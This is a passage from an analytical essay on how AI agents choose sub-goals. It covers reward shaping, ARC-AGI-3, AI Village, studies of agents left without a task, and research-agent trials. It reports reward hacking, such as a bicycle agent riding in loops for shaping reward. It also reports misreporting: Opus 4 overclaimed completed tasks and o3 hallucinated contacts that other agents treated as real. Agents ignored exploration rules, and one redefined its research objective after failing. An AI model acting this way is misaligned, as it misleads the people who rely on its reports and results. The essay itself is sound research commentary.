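Imitation accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Milestone rewards account for about 8 points, or just over a fifth, which is still substantial. They give the model feedback during the run, whereas a reward that arrives only at the end gives it little information about which earlier actions helped. Before reinforcement learning, the agent often spent its whole run on the first two milestones. After six rounds of training, it usually moved through the milestones in order.

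The method doesn't simply pay a fixed bonus for each milestone. The researchers trained a second network to estimate the agent's progress, P, on a scale from 0 to 1. They took successful runs, had Gemini mark when the agent reached each milestone, and let progress rise steadily in between. Suppose a run reaches the first of four milestones at step 2 and the second at step 4. Its progress is 0.25 at step 2, 0.375 at step 3 and 0.5 at step 4. The reward at each step is then

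r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

Here r is the ordinary reward for completing the task, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and α scales the milestone reward. The researchers set α to 0.3, so an agent that moves from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.075, compared with 1 for finishing the task.

### How milestone rewards can backfire

A milestone reward only approximates what the trainer wants, so an agent may find a way to collect it without making progress. In an example from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for moving towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop. A Factorio agent rewarded for each new furnace could similarly keep building and dismantling the same one.

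Rewards for early stages can also teach an agent to be short-sighted. In the earlier example with γ at 0.995, building the machine was worth 3,635 units and crafting by hand 2,000. If a trainer doubles the reward for every step of crafting to encourage the agent's first efforts, crafting becomes worth 4,000, and an agent that learns perfectly will never build the machine. A single bonus for the first crafted item would do much less harm, because the agent could collect it and then start building.

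Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The trainer assigns each state a potential, Φ(s), that reflects how promising it is, and adds the discounted change in potential to the ordinary reward:

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, nearly all of these additions cancel. The first two, for example, come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state, s₁, cancels out. After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the trainer sets the potential to zero at the end of the run, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so it changes the total reward for every behavior equally and doesn't affect which behavior is best.

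The method comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They trace some well-known failures of extra rewards to the use of rewards that aren't potential-based, and describe ways to build potentials from sub-goals. They also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best behaviour, unless the trainer can assume more about the environment.

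The γ in the formula prevents the agent from gaining shaping reward by going back and forth between states. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 0.5, then goes back. It gains 0.45 on the first move and loses 0.5 on the second, which is discounted to 0.45 because it comes a step later, so the total is zero. Without the γ in the formula, the agent would gain 0.5 and then lose 0.5, discounted to 0.45, for a net gain of 0.05.

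MiRA's formula leaves out this γ, although its training used a discount factor of 0.9. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a practical variant without the strict guarantee. They found that it worked only when the milestone reward was fairly weak. On a separate set of validation tasks, the success rate rose from 30.9 per cent with α at 0 to 36.4 per cent at 0.3, but fell to 25.5 per cent at 0.8. They conclude that large milestone rewards made the agent pursue milestones at the expense of the task. With true potential-based shaping, a larger α wouldn't change which behaviour is best, though it could still make learning less stable.

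The training also made agents more likely to stop too soon. They got stuck less often, but wrong endings rose to about 31 per cent. The researchers saw a similar rise in all their trained agents, and suggest that heavy rewards for successful endings taught the models to try to end a task before they were sure of the answer.

Even perfect shaping only preserves the objective the trainer has chosen. In the example, crafting by hand is the best policy at a discount factor of 0.98, and it stays the best whatever potential the trainer adds. MiRA's discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about 10 steps. That may be enough for finding an invoice, but it would make almost any long investment in Factorio look worthless.

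The choice of example runs could create a similar bias. For the initial training of the progress network, Wang and colleagues kept only successful runs of fewer than 15 steps, to exclude wandering. In a task that rewards long preparation, the same filter would remove the runs the agent most needed to learn from.

### Dividing up a goal and choosing one

In WebArena-Lite, the request determines many of the sub-goals, since an agent can't report an invoice's total without finding the invoice. Better results with milestones therefore show that the agent had trouble dividing up a known goal or tracking its progress, not that it would choose a poor goal on its own.

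MiRA would also be hard to apply to an instruction like "build the largest factory possible". It learns to recognize progress from successful runs, but a score-only task has no clear line between success and failure. A trainer could use the highest-scoring runs instead, but an agent that had only ever made chests would then learn to make chests faster.

Voyager would be a better starting point for testing how well a model chooses sub-goals, because its aim was open-ended. An experimenter could keep its harness and compare GPT-4's tasks with an expert's list for collecting as many kinds of item as possible. If the agent collected many more kinds with the expert's list, that would suggest GPT-4 had chosen poorly. Running the same comparison on a 2026 model would show whether newer models still need the list. These experiments can't show this because they used GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 and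 Gemma 3.

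## What do agents do when no goal is stated?

The agents in those experiments all knew roughly what they had to achieve. In other cases, the goal is hidden in the environment, too vague to act on directly, or missing altogether. If newer models choose better sub-goals, they should do better in these cases too.

Agents have become much better at finding hidden goals. The evidence on vague and missing goals is mostly anecdotal, and it is hard to judge whether an agent chose well when nobody has defined success.

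### Games that hide their goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces small turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out how the game behaves, and infer what counts as winning. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, lists "goal acquisition" among the new abilities the games would require. Human testers solved every game. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model at the March 2026 release, scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

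The score measures efficiency as well as success. The Decoder gives the formula for one level:

score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores 1 per cent for that level. A low score can therefore mean that the agent found the goal slowly. An agent that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline would score about 63 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

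Scores rose quickly after the release. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same kind of minimal harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

Some of the rise may come from practice at this type of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it scored below the older model on a game that combined its rules in an unfamiliar way.

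### How much of the difficulty was memory

Astra's score of 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. ARC Prize also ran Astra on a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for long conversations. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories (compaction). Astra's best score there was 99.9 per cent.

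| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning generally helped on the Standard harness but made almost no difference on the other harness. With a good memory and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. So it could infer the goal of nearly every game, and it did worse on the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had already worked out.

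OpenAI had described this problem in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model kept having to interpret the game afresh. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the oldest messages disappeared once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. (This was OpenAI's test of its own model.)

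It's unclear which of the two features matters more. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so Astra's increase from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent may come mostly from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. The better comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, still a very large gain.

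A harness can also help by containing a person's knowledge of the game. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out such harnesses, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter improves Astra's memory without specifying what it should look for.

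Astra's jump also makes it more plausible that forgetting, rather than poor objectives, held back some of the Factorio agents.

### Finding a goal is easier than choosing one

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal that its designers chose. The agent can see which level it is on, so if it tries something and moves up a level, it knows that it reached the goal and learns what the goal was. A Factorio agent gets no such confirmation that it chose a good goal.

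ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities the games test and defines it as identifying the right future state when rewards are sparse. It acknowledges that the games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Astra's near-perfect score therefore shows that a 2026 model can, with very little help, discover a goal that someone else has set, but we can't tell from it what the model would do if several goals were acceptable and some were worth much more than others.

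Astra did set some sub-goals of its own. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote software for each game before and during play. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Each program could remain useful in later levels. But the maze still had a right answer, so Astra could check whether its programs worked.

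### Agents with a computer and a vague goal

The best-known trial of vague goals is AI Village, which AI Digest runs and streams online. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the other agents. Every one to four weeks the organisers set a new goal, such as raising money for charity or reducing global poverty. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 16 goals and 19 models from April to December 2025.

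In July 2025 the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit and then test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, the agents formed sub-committees and wrote task descriptions, scoring rubrics and policies. Three of them independently produced nearly identical frameworks with the same name. On Day 118 a human organiser complained that the agents had done almost nothing except edit documents, and asked to see them "doing stuff". Claude Opus 4 then began building small web applications, about one every 25 minutes, and had reportedly completed more than 50 benchmark tasks by Day 128.

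Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. It describes two weeks of document-writing, but by its own day numbers this lasted ten days, from 18 to 28 July. The village ran for three hours a day at the time, so the agents spent at most about 30 hours on the documents. The count of 50 tasks is also unreliable, because Tekofsky says Opus 4 claimed more than 50 and had done only a fraction of them. The summary probably repeats Opus 4's own count as fact.

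The human told the agents to stop writing and start acting, but didn't set a target. Opus 4 started straight away, so this is a fairly good example of a model that had been able to build things all along but hadn't chosen to.

From Day 120 until the goal ended on Day 133, o3 tried to restore one deleted spreadsheet row by scrolling through the version history. Gemini 2.5 Pro wanted to make a documentary and spent days struggling with video-editing software. Both agents were acting, as the organiser had asked, but they couldn't operate the software or recognise that it was time to give up.

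Writing documents was also a reasonable start, since a benchmark needs tasks and scoring rules. These agents were good at writing but bad at using a mouse, so documents were the work they could do most reliably. The account contains no evidence that they chose documents for that reason.

### Early and late 2025 agents

Tekofsky reports that the agents improved greatly during the year. o3 regularly dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets and invented resources such as a budget, while GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro often expressed despair and gave up, but Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It finished 15 chess matches and 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 8 of each.

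Most of this improvement is in execution and persistence. An agent that finishes more exhibits hasn't necessarily chosen better ones. The comparison also favours the newer models a little, since GPT-5.2 joined late in the year and had much less time than o3 to go wrong. GPT-5, which arrived in August, also neglected its goals to work on spreadsheets, so not every new model showed this improvement.

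Tekofsky writes in the review that late 2025 agents stayed on task for longer but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. An agent that is good at carrying out tasks but poor at thinking of them would behave like this. However, Tekofsky gives no numbers, and the agents may have become less effective because the obvious tasks were also the most useful ones.

The agents' choices were closer to greedy during a week of playing games. The organisers asked the agents to complete as many games as they could. In the group chat, some agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the team repeated the exercise without this sharing, each agent stuck with the first game it chose.

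Tekofsky calls these results existence proofs because they show what agents can do but not how often they do it. Each model ran as a single copy with one accumulating memory, so a quirk of that memory could look like a trait of the model. The agents also influenced each other. When o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts, the others treated it as real and lost more than eight hours.

### More capable agents, less money

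The organisers repeated the charity goal in 2026. The 2025 agents had raised $1,984, but the 2026 agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, raised $510 in a similar number of hours. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience. In 2025, most donations came from people following the project, who could talk to the agents in the chat. By 2026, the chat was closed to humans, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty.

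The new agents produced more impressive material, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the village's history to monitor what was going on, which Tekofsky describes as a new kind of busywork.

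Commenting on an agents' blog looks like a short-sighted sub-goal when the goal is to raise as much money as possible, because it produces visible activity at once but hardly any money. Fundraising is also a looser task than running the vending machine in Vending-Bench 2, where the prompt names the business. The fundraising agents had to decide who their donors might be.

The agents' recent experience seems to have influenced that decision. They had spent the previous week interacting with other agents online, and they kept doing so. The models in the chemistry experiments similarly tended to propose more of what was already in their prompts.

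We can't tell how much money the agents lost through their poor choice of audience. Tekofsky doesn't report what each activity brought in, and stresses that the village is not a controlled experiment. The 2025 agents might have raised even less under the 2026 conditions.

### A week to do anything

Several times the organisers set no goal. In October 2025 they let the agents choose any project but, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), told them to avoid documents and spreadsheets and to stop reporting supposed software bugs, which were nearly always the agents' own misclicks. The organisers added these rules because the agents kept choosing such projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, and o3 worked on a program to post NASA's picture of the day. Despite the rule against documents, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a framework for AI governance and a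 retrospective of the village.

In December the organiser left out the ban, and the two Gemini agents went back to cataloguing bugs. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes their "Atlas of Friction", which had a name for each kind of obstacle. When the organiser explained that most of these bugs were user errors, one of the agents called the work a waste of time and changed course. The project had made some sense while the agent held its false belief about the computer.

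By February 2026 the agents were much more productive, but a lot of what they produced was about themselves. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that they compiled a time capsule, a directory of their own websites and a timeline of 487 events from the village's history. Their operations handbook grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over 50 essays on how agents work together. In a final essay it tried to summarize the series, but admitted it had not read most of it.

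The instruction may have encouraged this. The message telling the agents to pick a goal also included news of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retirement and an account of its 293 days and 928 hours in the village. Its instructions to keep acting and not to wait or monitor favour projects that always have a next step. But the agents were also supposed to choose something "new and different", and a history of the village was an odd response to that.

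The timeline project went well once the agents had something to check. They found that most of their dates were only approximate, built a table of verified dates from old transcripts, and corrected the rest. In effect they gave themselves a set target. (All three accounts of these weeks are also summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their details are uncertain.)

### Left alone with a memory

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied agents without a stated goal more systematically. He ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's final message in one cycle became its starting point in the next. The agent could store and search memories and message a human operator, who answered briefly, but it couldn't browse the web or run code.

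Szeider sorts the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In one of these, o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies, thought of a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes, and turned the idea into an algorithm. It then analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a simulation. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps itself and found four bugs.

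In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One copy of Gemini predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment. In the other seven runs, including all three Opus runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, while Grok's three runs each followed a different pattern.

Every model received the same system prompt, so the prompt can't explain the differences between them, but it may explain why so many agents wrote about themselves. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", existing in cycles with a lasting memory, and having no task. An agent that must explore, with only its memory and an operator available, has few subjects more accessible than itself. The operator also had some influence. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was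 to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate.

The consistency between runs is less striking than it seems, because Szeider ran each model only three times and, where he reports the temperature, set it at or near zero. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so low settings make repeated runs more alike.

The o3 run shows that a model from early 2025 could choose a project and pursue it in a sensible order for ten cycles. That is better than the small agent that kept writing calculators, although o3 is also a far stronger model. The study did not measure whether negative pheromones were worth spending ten cycles on.

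### Twelve weeks of living on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) left six agents running on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used Gemma 4. A timer woke each agent regularly. Each had a long-term memory and could rewrite the files that described its character and policies. Nobody assigned the agents a task, but each model call cost money from the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out would "die".

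The agents wrote essays, built websites, posted on social media and set up a system for vouching for one another. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, called sami, collected its essays into a book and sold one copy for $5, the first money any of them had earned on its own.

At first the agents mostly responded to messages. The software's original prompt described each agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own and encouraged it to stay silent when nobody had addressed it. In late April Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life "living in the real world". The share of messages sent without any prompting in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes during the run and acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own initiative from the effect of the new wording.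 Some projects also began with outside suggestions. For example, sami built a game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for it.

The budget gives these agents something close to a score. By that standard they did badly. None earned enough to keep itself going, and from May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The $5 from the book would have covered a third of one day. But even an agent with excellent judgement might have run out of money, because most online services require a phone number or a test that the user is human, which makes it very hard for an agent to earn anything.

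Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model which solves assigned problems competently is much weaker at finding the problems that would help it survive. This is a nearly pure example of the guided–unguided gap, observed in 2026 models, but they didn't measure the gap. They could have tested it by giving the same agents a specific plan for earning money and comparing the results. If the agents still earned nothing, their own choices would not be the main problem. The researchers instead propose adding a separate layer that sets goals and passes concrete tasks to the model, which would work only if the goals it set were good ones.

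### Calling a goal short-sighted without a score

If we call a sub-goal short-sighted, we are claiming that another would have achieved more in the end, but "more" has no fixed meaning without a score. If an agent spends a week writing essays, someone who wants useful software may consider the week wasted, while someone who enjoys the essays may consider it a success.

One option is to judge an agent's choices by its own aim. Sonnet 4.6's aim for its last essay was to draw the series together, so it would have done better to read the earlier essays first. This method works only when the agent states an aim and keeps to it.

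Another option is to use several standards at once. For each standard u, compare the early results of a project x with those of an alternative y, and then compare the totals. The project is clearly short-sighted if

u(x, early) > u(y, early) and u(x, total) < u(y, total) for every u

Suppose an agent with a free week can either write essays or build a search index for the village's records:

| Standard | Essays, first day | Essays, whole week | Index, first day | Index, whole week |
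|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers or users | 10 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Later projects that use it | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Original ideas | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The essays are short-sighted by the first two standards, because they start out better than the index but end up worse. That judgment no longer holds if original ideas also count, since the essays do better there. The test therefore identifies only the clearest cases of short-sightedness, and people may disagree about which standards to include. It also requires an estimate of what the index would have achieved, which is difficult when the agent never built it.

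In OpenLife's harness, a language model reviews what the agent did and what came of it, then describes the result in words, without numbers. Recurring lessons go into the agent's policy file, which the agent can follow or ignore. Masumori and colleagues argue that a single number would bring back the fixed objective they wanted to avoid. They haven't yet tested whether the method improves the agents' choices. A model that tends to write essays might also judge them favorably when it reviews its own work.

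Different models may also disagree. Szeider had all six of his models rate each run on a ten-point scale for signs of conscious experience, and ratings of the same run could range from 1 to 9. Whether a project was worthwhile is much easier to judge, but a researcher who relies on one model's judgment should at least check it against another's.

A more modest approach would be to have each agent write down, before it starts, what it wants to achieve and how someone else could tell whether it had succeeded. In October 2025 the AI Village organisers asked the agents to state their current goal at the start of each day. Comparing those statements with the week's work would show whether the agents' sub-goals served their aims. It wouldn't show whether the aims were worthwhile, so an agent could pass every time by planning to write another document.

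## Does the gap appear in research work?

An agent's choices can be judged more reliably in research, because people who have spent months on a question can tell whether an agent is making progress on it. Researchers also choose sub-goals constantly, deciding which idea to test first, what evidence would settle it and when to give up. In the most direct test so far, agents did all the engineering themselves but wrote papers that experts rejected.

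### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote each submission, and so knew its question unusually well, then reviewed the agent's result as they would any other conference paper.

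One question the agent had to answer was whether researchers could break down a language model's personas, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, into traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became much less accurate on new data, but not when changes in the data were harmless, and it had to work without access to the correct answers.

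Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors and access to the open web. The topic was fixed, but nobody suggested a promising approach. The agents knew that reviewers would use the NeurIPS form, which gives an overall score from 1 to 6, so this setup is close to a score-only setting. The persona agent had somewhat more guidance because its instructions listed three things to produce.

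### Good engineering, rejected papers

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Neither agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of eleven colleagues had expected before the runs that an agent would.

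Both reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. They still gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agent had studied five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", that seemed hand-picked. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which is close to circular.

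Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected to its reasoning. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen agreed from his own experience that those signals don't work, so the agent's individual findings may have been right. Its mistake was to generalise from them and stop looking.

### Direction, planning or execution?

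The agents' first ideas were sound, but problems began when they tested them. The persona agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. After five hours, the first method had produced some basic positive results, and the agent dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues say the tests were too small to justify these decisions.

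A weak test saves time at first but can make the whole project fail. Suppose that one of six ideas would work, that a 2-hour test has a 30 per cent chance of revealing it, and that a 15-hour test has an 80 per cent chance. Testing all six takes 12 hours with the short test and 90 with the long one. An agent with 120 hours can run the long tests and still have 30 hours to write the paper. If it runs the short ones, it will have 108 hours left but a 70 per cent chance of not having found the working idea.

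The agent may have chosen the short tests because its sub-goal was short-sighted, or it may have had the right sub-goal but planned poorly by misjudging how much evidence it needed.

The agents were also poor at revising their plans. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Either could have handed the question to a fresh copy of itself, with no failed attempts in its history, but they rarely used copies this way.

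When its alarms failed, the TabPFN agent changed its objective for the worse and set out to argue that no such alarm was possible. This is the closest the study comes to showing a poor choice of direction. The researchers' instructions may have encouraged it, because the agent had to produce a paper and couldn't simply report that it had failed.

Some of the faults were in execution. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time and later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues link this to the harness repeatedly compressing the agents' history. The bug also reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's 5 times, and each reset lost some of the agent's memory. But the two papers had much the same weaknesses, so the resets probably weren't the main cause.

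The faults lay mostly in planning the experiments and revising the approach, less in the initial direction, and least in the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues describe the central problem as a lack of judgement and creative problem-solving, but some of their co-authors prefer other explanations, such as myopia or an early belief that the agent could not abandon. One test would be to give the same agent the original researchers' experimental design. If it then wrote an acceptable paper, its choice of experiments was the main problem.

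### The check with a second model

To test whether the harness was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent also ran experiments that were too small, and it contributed nothing new. It did find a dataset with real-world changes, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

The two models mismanaged their budgets in opposite ways. Both Claude agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Telling an agent to explore for longer would therefore help only if the agent also saved enough of its budget to use what it found.

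Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. Opus 4.8 may also have been an unlucky choice of model, since it ran its vending machine worse than earlier Opus models. Both models now have successors, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5.

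### Research problems that come with a test

Agents do much better on research tasks where someone has already defined success. In CORE-Bench, for example, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of a small language model, a task where a program could score every attempt.

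GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems are a similar case in mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and experts have tried to solve some of them for decades. Nobody tells the model how to solve one, so it has to choose its own sub-goals, such as which intermediate result to prove first. But someone else has picked the question, and a complete proof settles it. If an intermediate step is bad, a checker can find the gap in the proof. Choosing a set of personality traits badly produces no comparable error, so the agent can go on collecting results that look like progress.

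As with the Kerbal and vending machine tests, though, the tasks also require different skills, which could explain some of the contrast.

### Does progress slow down on messier tasks?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked at a milder version of this contrast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR study that introduced the time horizon. They gave each task a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature that makes real work harder to define, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a scoring rule that the instructions don't state.

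Models did worse on messy tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

The trend supports the view that the weakness is disappearing, but only for moderately messy work. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If success kept falling by 8 percentage points for each added point of messiness, it would be roughly 45 to 95 percentage points lower on a research paper than on the average task, but they had no tasks in that range to test this. The gains on both halves were also similar, so the difference between them didn't shrink.

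The 16 features don't isolate the choice of objective either, because an agent can have a limited budget and a changing environment even when its task specifies exactly what it has to deliver.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

AI laboratories have far more experience with research agents than outside experimenters do, but they mostly measure how much work the agents do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

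By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which goes from deciding what to work on through design, building, running experiments and analysis to communication. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output.

Planning's share of the output is a poor measure of its influence, because output is counted in tokens. A decision to abandon a project may take one paragraph, while the code for a project that goes ahead may take millions of tokens. An agent could therefore set a laboratory's direction even if planning remained a small share of what it writes.

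OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company takes this as evidence that agents still need a lot of steering. But an intervention could be anything from correcting a bad research decision to supplying a missing password, and OpenAI doesn't break the figure down by type. Some of the tasks might also have succeeded without help.

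Anthropic published a different measure later that month. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. The word comes from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels:

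| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Identifies the problem, decides what work it needs, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude therefore "leads" a task that somebody else has chosen. The figure was below 1 per cent in February, so people have quickly come to trust Claude with larger tasks. But an agent that picks its own problems would be at AL5, and Anthropic found no area of its research at that level.

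The company used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Those models could overestimate how much Claude did, or miss human decisions that nobody wrote down. An outside group with access to the same records could check a sample of the ratings.

### Poor choices, or choices that nobody delegates?

People at both companies still set the direction, possibly because the models choose badly. But companies also have reasons to keep these decisions even if a model chooses well. OpenAI writes that progress towards AI that improves itself must depend on preserving human control. Experiments also compete for expensive computing power, and managers have to answer for how they spend it. If people always choose the problems, company records will contain no AI-chosen projects, however well the models would have chosen.

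Kirgis and colleagues removed this obstacle from every step after the choice of question. Their agents could pick the methods, data and experiments and start again at any time, but they used that freedom badly. This is the best evidence that delegation alone wouldn't solve the problem, at least with the models of mid-2026. The agents didn't have to choose the question, so the study can't show whether they would have found one worth six days of work.

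METR also looked at the issue from inside Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised another of METR's conclusions, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That suggests a limit on ability as well as on permission, but outsiders can't examine the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

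A more direct approach is to compare a model's choices with a person's before anyone acts on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in one such test by Anthropic, Claude's choice of the next research step matched the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Other reports say that Claude's choice beat the human's at those rates, which would be a much stronger result. If the figures only count matches, they don't show whether Claude's choices were better or worse when they differed from the human's.

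On either reading, models seem to be getting better at choosing a next step. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study often took sensible next steps, such as adding a check that a reviewer had suggested, while continuing with a project they should have abandoned. A test of single steps could miss this fault. A laboratory could test for it by letting agents choose and run projects with a small share of its computing power, then having researchers judge the results alongside those of human-chosen projects without knowing which were which.
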